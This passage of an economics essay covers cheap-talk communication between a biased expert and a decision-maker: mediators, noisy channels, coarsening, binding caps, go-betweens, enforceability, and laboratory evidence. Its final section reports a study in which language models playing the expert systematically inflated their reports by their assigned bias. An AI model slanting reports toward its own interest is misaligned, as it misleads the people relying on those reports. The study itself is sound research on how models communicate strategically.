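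### Yes-or-no decisions

In the standard example, the owner can choose any quantity. Many decisions offer only two options, such as buying or not, and the devices compare very differently in those cases.

The art dealer in Arieli has a piece that is equally likely to be an original, a fake that nobody can distinguish from an original, or a fake that an art expert would recognise. If no sale takes place, both sides get 0. A sale gives them:

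| The piece | Seller | Buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| Undetectable fake | 1 | −5 |
| Detectable fake | −5 | −5 |

The seller gets −5 in the last case because she will probably lose her reputation when somebody spots the fake.

A seller who can tell all three apart will recommend both the original and the undetectable fake. The buyer then faces an even chance of gaining 1 or losing 5, so he never buys and both sides get 0.

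Now suppose the seller knows from her source whether the piece is a fake but can't judge how good a fake it is. Selling a fake would give her 1 or −5 with equal probability, an average of −2, so she no longer wants to sell it. She recommends only originals, the buyer trusts her, and each side gets 1/3 on average.

None of the other devices can achieve this. Under any rule for turning her reports into sales, an original and an undetectable fake must have the same chance of being bought, because a seller who knows she has either one will send whatever report makes a sale most likely. Call that chance s, and the chance for a detectable fake t. The buyer's average payoff is

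(s − 5s − 5t)/3 = −(4s + 5t)/3

This is never above zero, so the buyer's best rule is never to buy. That holds for a mediator, for a noisy channel (a special case of a mediator), and even for a rule that binds the buyer.

Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023) prove in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* that if the decision-maker has only two actions, a mediator can't raise either party's payoff above what they could reach by talking to each other.

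Their argument builds on the step just used. All the states in which the expert wants "buy" must lead to the same probability of buying, and so must all the states in which she wants "don't buy". A rule therefore comes down to two probabilities, and the buyer's average payoff changes along a straight line as either one moves. Such a payoff is always highest at an extreme, and there are only three extremes: always buy, never buy, or do what the seller asks. Talk can produce whichever of the three is best for the buyer. (If the seller is indifferent in some state, she can simply ask for what the buyer prefers.)

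The theorem concerns mediators, but this argument holds whether or not the buyer is free to disobey, so a binding rule can't help him either. Of the four devices, only coarsening can improve on talk when the decision-maker has two options.

Limiting what the expert knows doesn't always help the decision-maker. If the dealer didn't care about her reputation and gained 1 from every sale, she would recommend every piece, no matter how little she knew. Ignorance helps in the example because it leaves her afraid of selling a bad fake.

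Arieli shows that in a two-action game, limiting the expert's knowledge never harms the decision-maker when it helps the expert. The only outcomes worth considering are that he ignores her or does what she asks. If the limit moves him from ignoring her to doing what she asks, he must be willing to do it, so he can't be worse off. Arieli also gives an algorithm for finding the best limit, whose running time grows only slightly faster than the number of states.

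A mediator can still affect an outsider. Arieli and colleagues describe a two-action game in which the expert and the decision-maker largely agree, while a third party gains only if the decision-maker makes one particular mistake. Talk alone never leads to that mistake, but a mediator can cause it a quarter of the time.

The theorem fails with three actions. Another of their games has three equally likely states, arranged in a circle. In each state, the decision-maker wants one action and the expert wants the action the decision-maker would want in the next state. A mediator who hears the state can toss a coin to choose which of the two actions to recommend. Any action he recommends is equally likely to be the one the decision-maker wants or the one the expert wants, so the decision-maker can't do better by disobeying. Each party gets the action it wants half the time. Without the mediator,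 no conversation gives either of them that much.

### A game that reverses the ranking

Three actions are also enough to reverse the ranking at b = 0.10. The payoffs in the following game are invented, but the game follows the pattern of Myerson's carrier pigeon. States A and B are equally likely. Action x suits A, action z suits B, and y is a compromise. Each pair gives the expert's payoff and then the decision-maker's.

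| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

The devices give these average payoffs:

| Device | Decision-maker | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Any coarsening | 2 | 1 |
| Pigeon that arrives half the time | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Best mediator | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| Binding rule without lotteries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best binding rule with lotteries | 2.75 | 2 |

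**No device, or coarsening.** A decision-maker who knows nothing chooses y and gets 2, since x or z would give her 1.5. She chooses y as long as she puts the probability of A between 1/3 and 2/3. An expert who puts that probability at p expects 1 + 2p from x, 2 − 2p from y and −p from z. He never wants z, and he prefers y to x only if p is at most 1/4. If he asked for y rather than x, the decision-maker would infer that the probability of A is at most 1/4 and choose z. He therefore never makes that request, whatever survey he has seen. The same reasoning covers a perfectly informed expert, for whom p is 0 or 1, so talk conveys nothing with or without coarsening.

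As in Myerson's example, the expert sends a pigeon only in state A, and half of all pigeons get lost. The decision-maker chooses x if a pigeon arrives. If none does, the probability of A is 1/3, and she is just willing to choose y. Her payoff averages 2.5 in state A and is 2 in state B, so her overall average is 2.25. In state B, the expert has no reason to send a pigeon, because doing so would lower his average payoff from 2 to 1.5.

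**The mediator.** Let α be the chance that he recommends y after a report of A, and β the chance that he does so after a report of B. Otherwise he recommends the action that suits the reported state. An honest expert in state B gets 2β. By reporting A he would get (1 − α) + 2α, so honesty requires

2β ≥ 1 + α

The decision-maker follows a recommendation of y only if the state is A at least a third of the time, so

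2α ≥ β

Adding the two conditions gives α + β ≥ 1. The decision-maker would get 3 if every action suited the state, and each compromise costs her 1. Her average is therefore at most 3 − 1/2 = 2.5, and she gets exactly that when α is 1/3 and β is 2/3. (A mediator could also recommend x in state B or z in state A, but each such mistake costs her 3, more than any relaxation of the conditions is worth.)

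Under a binding rule, only the first condition remains, because the decision-maker no longer has a choice. The best rule sets α to 0 and β to 1/2, so she takes x after a report of A and tosses a coin between y and z after a report of B. She gets 3 in state A and 2.5 in state B, an average of 2.75. Without lotteries, the most she can get is an average of 2.5, by letting the expert choose between x and y.

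A lottery helps the decision-maker in this game. The expert reports state B honestly as long as doing so gets him y at least half the time, so she can take z, the action she wants in that state, the other half of the time. In the standard example, lotteries are useless to the owner because an unpredictable order hurts her as much as it hurts the rep.

The two parties also disagree about the devices that leave the decision-maker free to choose. She prefers the best mediator to the pigeon, while the expert prefers the pigeon. In the standard example, they would always agree about such devices.

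Coarsening the expert's information was unlikely to beat using a mediator here because there are only two states. Lyu and Suen argue that if an expert with a vague survey is willing to report its result, a fully informed expert is willing to report the state to a mediator who then adds the same vagueness. If he prefers one action when he thinks A is likely and another when he thinks B is likely, certainty only strengthens those preferences. This reasoning fails with many states, because the rep who knows that demand is 150 belongs in the lowest fifth but wants to be placed in a higher one.

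### Using more than one device

A decision-maker can use more than one device. Ivanov finds that limiting the expert's knowledge and delegating the decision can be complements or substitutes, depending on whether the decision-maker can control which actions the expert may choose.

Suppose first that she can't. If given the decision, a rep who has a bias of 100 coats and knows only which fifth of its range demand falls in will order 100 more than he expects to sell. The owner loses 0.0033 from his ignorance and 0.0100 from his bias, or 0.0133 in total. She should limit his knowledge or give him authority, but not both, because she loses only 0.0033 if she keeps the decision and listens to him, and 0.0100 if she hands it to a fully informed rep.

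If the owner can fix a list of permitted orders, the devices work well together. Suppose the survey shows which seventh of the range demand is in, and the supplier accepts only orders 29 coats above the average for each seventh. A rep who sees the lowest seventh expects demand of 71 and wants an order of 171. That is halfway between the two smallest permitted orders, 100 and 243, so he is content to take the smaller. The same holds for the higher sevenths. The owner's loss is 0.0025, a quarter less than with the best survey alone, and the rep can be allowed to know more.

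The combination helps far more at a bias of 300 coats, where a survey alone achieves nothing. Suppose the survey shows which half of the range demand is in, and the owner commits to ordering either 300 or 800. A rep who learns that demand is in the lower half expects 250 and wants 550, exactly halfway between the two orders, so he gains nothing by lying and reports honestly. The loss is 0.0233, less than half the loss under the best cap with a fully informed rep. The rep has to trust the owner to order 50 coats more than she would like, whereas the cap sometimes requires her to order 300 too many.

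Without making any promise, the owner can do better than the cap at this bias by combining the survey with a noisy channel. The rep again learns only which half demand is in. He sends a letter if it is in the upper half and stays silent otherwise, and one letter in four goes missing. In eight typical seasons, demand is low four times and high four times, and one of the four letters gets lost. Average demand over the five silent seasons is (4 × 250 + 750)/5 = 350, so the owner orders 350 after silence and 750 after a letter. A rep who sees the lower half wants 550, which is equally far from both orders, so he gains nothing by sending a letter and stays silent. The owner's loss is 0.0458, compared with 0.0700 for the best noise with a fully informed rep and 0.0540 for the cap.

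Another scheme, from Ivanov, combines limits on knowledge with repeated reports. The decision-maker sets a fixed series of yes-or-no tests, starting at the top of the range and working down. In the coat example, the rep might first learn whether demand is above 990, then whether it is above 980, and so on, reporting after each test. The owner places her order as soon as he answers yes.

A rep who has just learned that demand is about 705 would like an order of 805, but waiting can only bring a smaller one, so he answers yes. A rep who learns only that demand is below 700 expects 350 and wants an order of 450. A false yes would commit the owner to about 705, so he does better to answer no and keep learning.

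With a uniform state, the method reveals any state above 4b almost exactly. When the bias is 100 coats, that means any demand above 400. A final test at 200 then splits the remaining range, and the owner's loss is about 0.0013, compared with 0.0033 for the best single survey. Ivanov proves that this advantage grows without limit as the bias shrinks. He suggests that Congress could set a weapon's budget this way, by having the military test the weapon at progressively lower temperatures and report each result.

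Some devices work worse together. In the earlier example, the commission is equally likely to leave the rep with a bias of 0 or 200 coats. With a mediator, the company did best to announce the bias first, but under a cap it should keep quiet. Without an announcement, the two sides act as though the bias were 100 coats, and the owner loses 0.0087. After an announcement, she loses either nothing or 0.0293, an average of 0.0147. Jain and Roy find that at low levels of conflict, a decision-maker who can commit to a rule does best to publish nothing about the bias, because a cap already handles small conflicts with little loss and an announcement only makes some of them larger.

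## Whether the channel, the mediator and the promise can be trusted

The figures so far assume that a device stays in place after the owner and the rep agree on it. But once the rep has seen the market, at least one of them would often rather abandon it.

### Copies and second questions

With a bias of 100 coats, the best courier loses one letter in 126. If demand is 900 and the rep's letter goes missing, he gets an order of 100 when he wanted 1,000. He can protect himself by sending a second copy with another courier, since the owner can't tell a copy that arrives alone from a single letter. If the couriers' errors are independent, k copies all go missing with probability ε^k, which is one time in 15,876 for two copies.

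Every rep who writes wants his letter to arrive, so they all send copies. Once the owner expects this, silence again means that demand is very low, and she cuts her order when no letter arrives. The indifference conditions for the noisy channel then imply that a rep stays silent only if demand is less than one coat. The owner's loss returns to 0.0308, and only about 3% of the gain from noise is left. If the rep always sent exactly two copies, the owner could restore the gain by hiring couriers who lose one letter in eleven, but he is free to send a third.

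The owner is also tempted to ask for more information. When she hears nothing, she orders 100, knowing there is a 16% chance that a letter has gone missing. Suppose she instead phones the rep and asks whether demand is above or below 216. If she believes him, her best orders are 608 and 24. He has no reason to lie, because at a demand of exactly 216 he wants 316, which is halfway between the two orders. The call cuts her expected squared error in such a season from 0.046 to 0.007. But a rep who expects the call knows that silence now leads to an order of about 24 when demand is low. Unless demand is below about 2 coats, he does better to write "medium" and get 180, so he almost never stays silent and the code stops working.

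She could also secretly switch to a courier who never fails. As long as the rep believes letters can go missing, this lowers her loss from 0.0300 to 0.0280. He would have trouble catching her, because even the agreed courier has more than a one in three chance of delivering 126 letters in a row.

The noise therefore has to be beyond both parties' control, and they must have no chance to talk again before the order goes in. A deadline might be enough if the letter arrives on the last day for ordering. Jain and Roy similarly assume that the decision is irreversible, which rules out a second conversation after more becomes known. The two-round conversation needs the same protection, because when its lottery ends the talk, a rep with demand of 250 gets an order of 600 instead of 300, and both he and the owner would rather keep talking.

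### Committing not to look

A decision-maker may be able to bind herself to a blurred view of what the expert does. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) gives the example of a company branch that is viable with probability 2/3. The branch manager knows whether it is viable and decides whether to buy new equipment. The company's chief operations officer then decides whether to close the branch. The officer gets 1 for the right decision and 0 for the wrong one. The manager gets 2 if the branch stays open, plus 1 if his investment suits its prospects.

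If the decision-maker can see what managers buy, the manager of a failing branch buys equipment to make it look viable. The decision-maker therefore learns nothing from the purchases, keeps every branch open and makes the right decision two times in three.

Now suppose the officer lets a middle manager look in her place. The middle manager reports "fine" whenever the branch has invested, and otherwise reports "fine" or "bad" with equal probability. The manager of a failing branch gets 2 for certain by investing. If he doesn't invest, he gets 3 or 1 with equal probability, which also averages 2, so he is willing to save the money. The officer closes the branch after "bad", keeps it open after "fine", and is right five times in six.

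She could be right every time that year by visiting the branch herself, but a manager who expected a visit would invest. The arrangement works only if she really can't see the branch's accounts.

Whitmeyer proves that when the decision-maker has two options and doesn't care about the expert's message for its own sake, a blurred view is worth as much as a binding rule. The best rule the officer could commit to must do at least as well as keeping every branch open, which is what she would do with no information. So in the cases where the rule requires closing, closing must be at least as good on average as staying open. Setting those cases aside can only strengthen the argument for staying open in the rest, so she would follow the rule even if she were free to break it.

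The manager's message is costly because he loses something by investing wrongly. If messages were free and there were only two options, neither a blurred view nor a binding rule could improve on talk. The theorem does not extend to the coat example either, where the owner can order any quantity and a binding rule does far better than any blurred view.

### Go-betweens with aims of their own

The mediators discussed so far have no stake in the decision. A real go-between, such as a regional sales director or a buyer's agent, will usually care about the size of the order. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, shows that whatever the expert's bias, some self-interested mediator serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral one.

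The right go-between is biased in the opposite direction from the expert. The following example uses formulas from *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011). Suppose the rep wants 300 coats more than demand, and the go-between wants 133 fewer than demand. The rep tells the go-between whether demand is below or above 133. The owner orders 300 coats if the go-between says "low" and 567 if he says "high".

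A go-between who hears "low" expects demand of 67 and wants the smallest order he can get, so he passes the message on. If he hears "high", he expects demand of 567 and wants an order of 433, exactly halfway between the two possible orders. He doesn't mind which message he sends, and in equilibrium he says "low" about 13% of the time. This matches the best error rate for a noisy channel at this bias, and the owner's loss is the same 0.0700. Nobody has to trust the go-between to be neutral, but everyone has to know roughly what he wants:

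| Order the go-between wants | Owner's loss |
|---|---|
| 67 below demand | 0.0833 |
| 100 below demand | 0.0733 |
| 133 below demand | 0.0700 |
| 167 below demand | 0.0733 |
| 200 below demand | 0.0833 |

Ambrus and colleagues explain how a man who is indifferent can appear to randomise at exactly the right rate. The rep and the owner need only be slightly unsure of his bias, so that they can't predict what he will do. If he wants orders a little smaller than they think, he always turns "high" into "low", and if he wants them a little larger, he never does.

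A go-between who wants exactly what the owner wants can't help, because he would tell her everything he learned, and the rep might as well be talking to her. *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction as the expert...* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) credits Ivanov with this result, and with showing that a go-between who has the same bias as the expert, but less of it, can't help either.

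They then show that an agent with a stronger bias than the expert's sometimes can help. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 0, 100, 200 or 300 coats, and the rep wants the owner to order 60 more than demand. In the best equilibrium of direct talk, the owner learns only whether there is any demand, because a rep with no demand would claim 100 if she would believe him. Now let the rep report through an agent who is usually neutral but one time in ten secretly wants 100 coats more than demand. The partisan agent changes "none" to "100", and "100" to "200 or more". The owner therefore orders 0 when she hears "none", 90 when she hears "100", and 243 when she hears "200 or more". A rep with no demand who claimed 100 would usually get 90, which he prefers to 0, but one time in ten he would get 243, far more than he wants. That risk keeps him honest, and the owner's expected squared error falls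 by 60%. In this setting, such an agent helps only if direct talk already conveys some information.

All these gains depend on somebody acting unpredictably. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, find that when nobody randomises, a chain of go-betweens never improves on direct talk, and their order makes no difference. If the rep's bias is 100 coats, for instance, direct talk leads to orders of 150 and 650. A go-between passes both messages on faithfully if his own ideal order is within 250 coats of demand. Both messages reach the end of a chain if every member meets this condition, so the position of the most biased member doesn't matter. None of these conclusions holds when go-betweens randomise.

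The owner can also use two untrustworthy go-betweens as a check on each other. Suppose each wants her to order 800 more coats than customers demand. Either of them alone would report every "low" as "high". If the rep tells both, and both report to the owner, she can threaten to order nothing when their reports differ, so neither gains by being the only one to lie. But this works only if a contradiction convinces her that there is no demand at all, which is a strange conclusion to draw.

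Even a neutral mediator needs a rule to follow, and the owner and the rep have to agree on it before the rep studies the market. A rep who already knew demand would favour whichever rule suited him that season, and his choice could reveal some of what he knew. Salamanca's *Mediation Design by an Informed Party* analyses an expert who chooses the rule after learning his information.

### Replacing the mediator with a protocol

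If the two sides can't find a mediator they trust, they might use a machine. Lehrer (1996) proved that a deterministic machine that takes private inputs and announces a public result can replace a mediator who coordinates what players do.

A similar machine would work for the coats. The rep enters his report and a whole number from 0 to 125, and the owner enters another number from the same range. If the two numbers add up to a multiple of 126, the machine recommends an order of 100. Otherwise it follows the report. As with the lottery in the two-round conversation, neither side can change the odds alone. The owner doesn't know the rep's number, so she can't tell whether a recommendation of 100 came from the report or from the sum of the numbers.

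Cryptography can in principle remove the need for even the machine. The owner and the expert can exchange encrypted messages so that the owner learns the recommendation and nothing else about the report, as long as she can't break the encryption. But she can still ask to run the procedure again. If the first run recommends 100 and the second 660, she knows the first was a stray.

Either side can also quit halfway, so the two need a credible way to punish that. Suppose the owner would order 500 if the procedure broke down, as she would with no information. A rep with demand of 450 wants an order of 550, and the procedure would almost certainly give him 660, so he does better to quit and get 500. An order of 0 would deter every rep, but an owner who suspects a technical fault will hardly want to place it.

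Without encryption, two people can't always replace a mediator with conversation. When the bias is between 125 and 500 coats, no conversation of fixed maximum length matches the mediator. Imre Bárány and Françoise Forges showed in the early 1990s that four or more players can often replace a mediator with plain conversation. They can send each piece of information by several routes, which exposes a single liar. If three reps all knew demand and couldn't collude, the owner could ask each of them and go with the majority, but with only one rep, nobody can contradict him.

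### Breaking the rule once the report is in

With a bias of 100 coats and a cap of 900, the owner gains by breaking the rule whenever the rep asks for less than the cap. She avoids a squared error of 0.0100 by ordering 100 fewer coats than he asks for. If she did this whenever she could, her loss would fall from 0.0087 to 0.0007 for as long as the rep kept trusting her.

He would notice the first time, because he sees the order. If he never trusted her again, the two would be back to ordinary talk, which costs her 0.0222 more than the rule in every later season. Suppose she values each season at δ times the one before. Keeping the promise is worthwhile if

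gain from one breach ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × extra loss in each later season

| Bias b | Gain from one breach | Extra loss per later season | Smallest δ that keeps her honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0222 | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.1600 | 0.0087 | 0.95 |

Even a fairly impatient owner keeps her word when the bias is small. When the bias is 400 coats, she has a lot to gain by cheating and little to lose afterwards, because the rule was barely better than talk.

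The calculation assumes that the rep would really stop cooperating for good after a breach, although this hurts him too. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (Kivinen and Kuzmics, 2025) examines what happens if the parties can make up instead. In its model, an expert and a decision-maker face a new, unrelated problem each time, and both see the truth afterwards. If they are patient and permanent silence is a believable threat, the decision-maker can get everything she wants, because the expert reports honestly and she acts on every report. If they can renegotiate, she can't get close to that, because both would rather forgive a lie than stop talking.

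Compromises can last, and in the version with a constant bias, the order always falls between what the two sides want, at least slightly nearer to what the owner wants. A rep who lies is punished with a period in which he must report honestly while the owner orders too little at high demand, which hurts him more than her. If a compromise 49 coats above demand held up, the owner would lose 0.0024 and the rep 0.0026, and both would be better off than under the cap. But both must be able to see afterwards what demand really was, whereas a breach of the cap is visible at once.

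The owner could instead give up the chance to cheat. If the rep enters his order directly in the supplier's system, which automatically ships any order up to 900 coats, she has no decision left to make. The arrangement also has to prevent her from cancelling 100 coats the next morning or returning them for a full refund, because either would let her go back on her promise.

The cap has an advantage over noise because the owner and the rep never both want to break it. A rep who asks for less than 900 gets what he wants and will refuse any change. One who asks for 900 may want more, but the owner has no reason to agree, because 900 is already the best order for her. A contract that the rep can enforce is therefore enough. With noise, a letter from a rep with high demand can go missing. Both sides would then want him to resend it, so neither can be relied on to prevent that.

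### A rep who looks further

With coarsening, the rep is the one tempted to cheat, by secretly learning the exact demand. At a bias of 100 coats, this lowers his expected loss by 0.0080 a season, so he will do it if it costs him less than that. The owner may be able to detect the cheating from his reports. A rep who knows the exact demand reports the top fifth whenever demand is above 700, or three seasons in ten instead of two, and reports the bottom fifth in only one season in ten. On average, though, she would need nearly sixty seasons of reports before the evidence against him reached twenty to one.

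## How people and language models behave under these devices

The calculations so far assume that both sides reason correctly, even about letters that may have gone missing. Economists have tested some of the devices on volunteers who play the expert and the decision-maker for money.

### Talk without a device

In ordinary talk, people tend to reveal more than theory predicts. In a 2006 experiment by Cai and Wang on the Crawford–Sobel model, cited by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, experts revealed less as interests diverged, but still more than in the most informative equilibrium. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* finds that this and other known departures from theory, including exaggeration, persist when people write freely instead of sending numbers. Outcomes do become more efficient with free text, and senders gain more than receivers.

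An owner needs any device less if her rep is more honest than his own interests call for, and noise would garble his honest messages too. But she can't count on such honesty. In the experiments in *Strategic information transmission and social preferences* (2025), the two sides' interests conflicted only some of the time. Some senders deceived receivers even when they had nothing to gain, and there was more miscommunication than in earlier work.

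### Noise that protects the speaker

Survey researchers have used noise to encourage honesty since 1965, when Stanley Warner proposed randomised response. In one common version, a person answering an embarrassing question tosses a coin that nobody else can see. On heads he says "yes" whatever the truth, and on tails he answers honestly. A "yes" doesn't prove that his true answer is "yes", but the researcher can still estimate the share of people for whom it is. If 60% say "yes", about 50 of those percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who tossed tails, which is a fifth of that half, so the true answer is "yes" for about 20% of people.

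*Eliciting private information with noise* (2019), by Andreas Blume, Ernest Lai and Wooyoung Lim, models randomized response as a game and tests it in the laboratory. People told the truth more often with the random device than without it, even when the truth made them look worse. But the device also scrambled honest answers, and on balance the answers were less informative than answers to direct questions. The theory had predicted they would be at least as informative.

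Noise can also make people less honest. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2018), in *When and why randomized response techniques (fail to) elicit the truth*, report nine experiments in which innocent people worried that a harmless answer would look like an admission. Suppose 20% of people are guilty, and a quarter of the innocent people who get heads say "no" when they are supposed to say "yes". Then only 50% of people say "yes", so the researcher concludes that nobody is guilty. In several of the experiments, the technique gave lower estimates than simply asking.

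These are imperfect tests of a noisy channel because the person answering flips the coin himself and can ignore the result, whereas a rep can't choose whether his letter goes missing.

### A mediator with one expert

Blume, Lai and Lim (2019), in *Mediated Talk*, ran a closer test, using a game much like the one with the carrier pigeon. States A and B are equally likely, and each pair of payoffs gives the expert's first:

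| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 110, 120 | 60, 100 | 10, 0 |
| State B | 80, 0 | 130, 90 | 10, 120 |

In direct talk, an expert who admits that the state is B gets z, which pays him 10, so he claims A. In theory, the messages then carry no information, the decision-maker always chooses y, and each side earns 95 on average.

The mediator was a computer that passed on every report of B but changed half of all reports of A to B. If experts are honest, a message of B comes from state A one time in three, and the decision-maker's best response to it is y. An expert in state B then gets 130 by telling the truth and an average of 105 by lying. The predicted average payoffs rise to 107.5 for the expert and 100 for the decision-maker.

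The experimenters recruited 456 students in Hong Kong, who played 60 rounds with changing partners. Some talked directly and others through the computer. The wording of the messages, which named either states or actions, made no difference by the end. In the last ten rounds:

| | Direct talk | Mediated talk |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in state B who admitted it | 12% | 75% |
| Decision-makers who chose x after hearing A | 13% | 68% |
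| Expert's average payoff | 80.9 | 85.8 |
| Decision-maker's average payoff | 85.6 | 90.4 |

The mediator clearly made experts more honest and kept them honest. In the first ten rounds of direct talk, 39% of experts in state B admitted that the state was B, so the extra honesty there mostly wore off with practice.

The payoffs are less encouraging, since a decision-maker who ignored every message and always chose y would have averaged 95, more than either group achieved. One reason is that 23% of decision-makers chose z after receiving message B from the mediator. This was a mistake whatever they believed about the experts, because z is worth choosing only if the probability of state B is above 77%, and after this message it can't exceed 67%. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the players treated mediated messages as if they came directly from the expert.

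The remaining lies also did harm. Choosing x after a message of A is worthwhile only if fewer than two in nine experts in state B claim to be in A, and in the last ten rounds a quarter of them did. A decision-maker who heard A in those rounds would have averaged about 98 from y and 96 from x, so even a perfectly rational one had nothing to gain from the mediator. I think the experiment is good evidence that garbling makes people more honest, but weak evidence that it helps the decision-maker.

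In the coat example with a bias of 100 coats, the noisy channel would fail if one owner in five forgot that letters can go missing. Those owners would order too little when they heard nothing, so reps who were almost indifferent between silence and "medium" would send "medium" instead. A larger share of silences would then be lost letters, and the owners who remembered that letters can go missing would order more after a silence, until no rep wanted to stay silent. At an error rate of one in 126, the third message remains in use only if fewer than about 15% of owners make this mistake.

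### A mediator between two rivals

The Hong Kong mediator changed more reports than it had to. With these payoffs, the best rule would change only 30% of reports of A, but it would leave the decision-maker indifferent between y and z after a message of B. The experimenters wanted her to have a clear reason to choose y.

Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, did use the best rule. In their bargaining game, two players divide 100 points, and each knows whether he is strong or weak but not whether the other is. If they fail to agree, they fight and the total shrinks to 70. A strong player takes all 70 from a weak one, and equally matched players get 35 each.

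In half of the sessions, each player had an even chance of being strong. The computer mediator heard both players' claims in private and followed a rule that everyone could see:

| Claims | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 70–30 for the strong player five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 half the time, otherwise refuses to mediate |

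In the best equilibrium, everyone is honest, both players accept every proposal, and 87.5% of disputes end peacefully. In the other sessions, where one player in three was strong, the best rule never hides the opponent's claim, and the predicted rate of peace is 78%.

The 144 participants, mostly students at Columbia University and Barnard College, played 20 rounds of direct talk, 20 with the computer, and 20 with a fellow participant as the mediator.

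| | Direct talk | Computer mediator | Human mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak players who admitted it (half strong) | 31% | 57% | 38% |
| Weak players who admitted it (a third strong) | 30% | 64% | 49% |
| Peace (half strong) | 57% | 55% | 50% |
| Peace (a third strong) | 49% | 46% | 40% |

The computer roughly doubled honesty among weak players without making peace any more common.

To see why, suppose half of all players are strong and a strong player receives a 50–50 proposal. Accepting earns him 15 points more than fighting if his opponent is also strong, and 20 points less if his opponent is weak. When everyone is honest, he faces a strong opponent four times for every three times he faces a weak one. The gains and losses cancel (4 × 15 = 3 × 20), so he is only just willing to accept.

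Any lying by weak players tips a strong player who is offered 50–50 towards fighting. A weak player who claims to be strong is more likely to get a 50–50 proposal against a strong opponent, so the proposal becomes a sign that the other side is weak. Strong players also have more reason to fight if they expect each other to reject 50–50, because accepting then makes a difference only against a weak opponent, when it loses points. In a second equilibrium, everyone is honest and strong players reject every equal split, and the rate of peace falls to 56%.

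In the laboratory, strong players who had been honest rejected more than a third of these proposals. They rejected fewer than the theory predicts when some people lie, but enough to cancel the benefit of greater honesty.

Mediation also failed to increase peace in the sessions with fewer strong players, which didn't have this weakness. Many weak players lied in those sessions too. A strong player could also claim to be weak and reject any offer without losing anything, because he got the same payoff by fighting as by telling the truth and settling. Casella and colleagues find that small departures from the best strategy generally reduce the players' payoffs only slightly but cause a lot of conflict.

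A shop owner wouldn't face quite the same problem, because she can respond to a little lying by changing her order by a few coats, whereas a player in this game must either accept or fight. But the best rules for mediators often work by leaving somebody almost indifferent between their options, and people in that position are unpredictable. A rule that gives up some of the theoretical gain for a clearer incentive may do better in practice.

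### Delegation and vaguer experts

Delegation requires less subtle reasoning from the decision-maker. In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) let decision-makers choose between handing over the decision completely and keeping it while listening to the expert. In one of their two games, where delegation was worse for the players than even uninformative talk, decision-makers almost always kept control and experts told them the truth. In the other game, decision-makers chose delegation significantly more often than keeping control.

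Limits on delegation are more like the capped rule. In *Communication versus (restricted) delegation*, Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016) had managers decide how much authority to give better-informed workers whose interests often, but not always, matched the manager's. As predicted, managers set tighter limits when interests were less aligned. But workers who could only send messages revealed more than they would in any equilibrium without randomisation. Neither a dislike of lying nor gullible managers seems to explain this. Behaviour was closer to an equilibrium in which players randomise, where communication works better than the best limited delegation.

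That reverses the ranking in the coat example, where the cap does far better than talk. The two settings differ, since the rep in the coat example always wants 100 coats too many. Still, a manager who relies on theory to compare talk with a binding rule may underrate how well talk would work in practice.

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2016), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested a partial restriction on the choices of a legislature advised by two committees. Under one procedure the legislature could choose freely, and under the other it had to choose between a committee's proposal and the status quo. The committees' information improved the legislature's decisions despite the conflicts of interest.

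Coarsening has the largest theoretical gain at a bias of 100 coats, but the least evidence. All these experiments give the expert exact knowledge of whatever he is reporting on, and nobody seems to have tried giving him a deliberately vague survey. There is some reason for optimism, because coarsening makes the players' task simpler. The rep reports what he saw, and the owner takes the report at face value without having to allow for missing letters.

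The best survey can leave the rep indifferent between lying and telling the truth too, though, because its five cells are only just far enough apart to keep him honest. With four cells, a rep who sees the lowest one wants an order of 225 and can get 125 or 375, so lying clearly hurts him. The owner's theoretical loss rises from 0.0033 to 0.0052, which may be worth accepting for a rule that people are more likely to follow.

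### Language models as experts

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the expert in the standard example, with biases from 0 to 0.12, and collected almost 40,000 messages. The decision-maker was a statistical program that had learned from recorded messages how each model's reports related to the state.

The models revealed far more than they would in equilibrium. On a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything), their messages scored 0.96 at a bias of 0.01, compared with 0.53 in the best equilibrium. At a bias of 0.12 they scored 0.82, compared with 0.18. These averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16% of its messages. Telling a model to maximise its own payoff, or to be honest, made almost no difference.

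The models typically reported the state plus their bias, like a rep who always adds 100 coats, so their reports weren't plainly honest. A decision-maker who knows the habit can subtract the bias and recover the state. A strategic rep would respond by adding more, but the models didn't.

At a bias of 0.12, the models' median loss was 0.0163. The bias accounts for 0.0144 of this, which leaves the decision-maker with a loss of about 0.002. She would lose 0.0352 in the best equilibrium of ordinary talk and 0.0052 with a four-cell survey. With an expert who behaves like these models, she would do better to correct his reports than to limit what he knows.

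She has to know the bias to do that. If she takes the reported number at face value, she loses 0.0144 and takes exactly the action the model's bias favors. The same exaggeration achieves nothing against the statistical program.

The models may also have had no reason to be vague. The program had already learned to undo the exaggeration, so hiding information would only have increased the model's own loss. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the four reasoning models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, and the other four almost never did. Following the hint usually lowered the model's payoff. Some of the correct answers may reflect recall or compliance, because the formula is standard and very likely appears in training data. When the hint gave an impossible number of intervals, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly stated the true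 ones instead, in 9% to 35% of its messages. The study therefore doesn't show how models would behave when vagueness raises their payoff.

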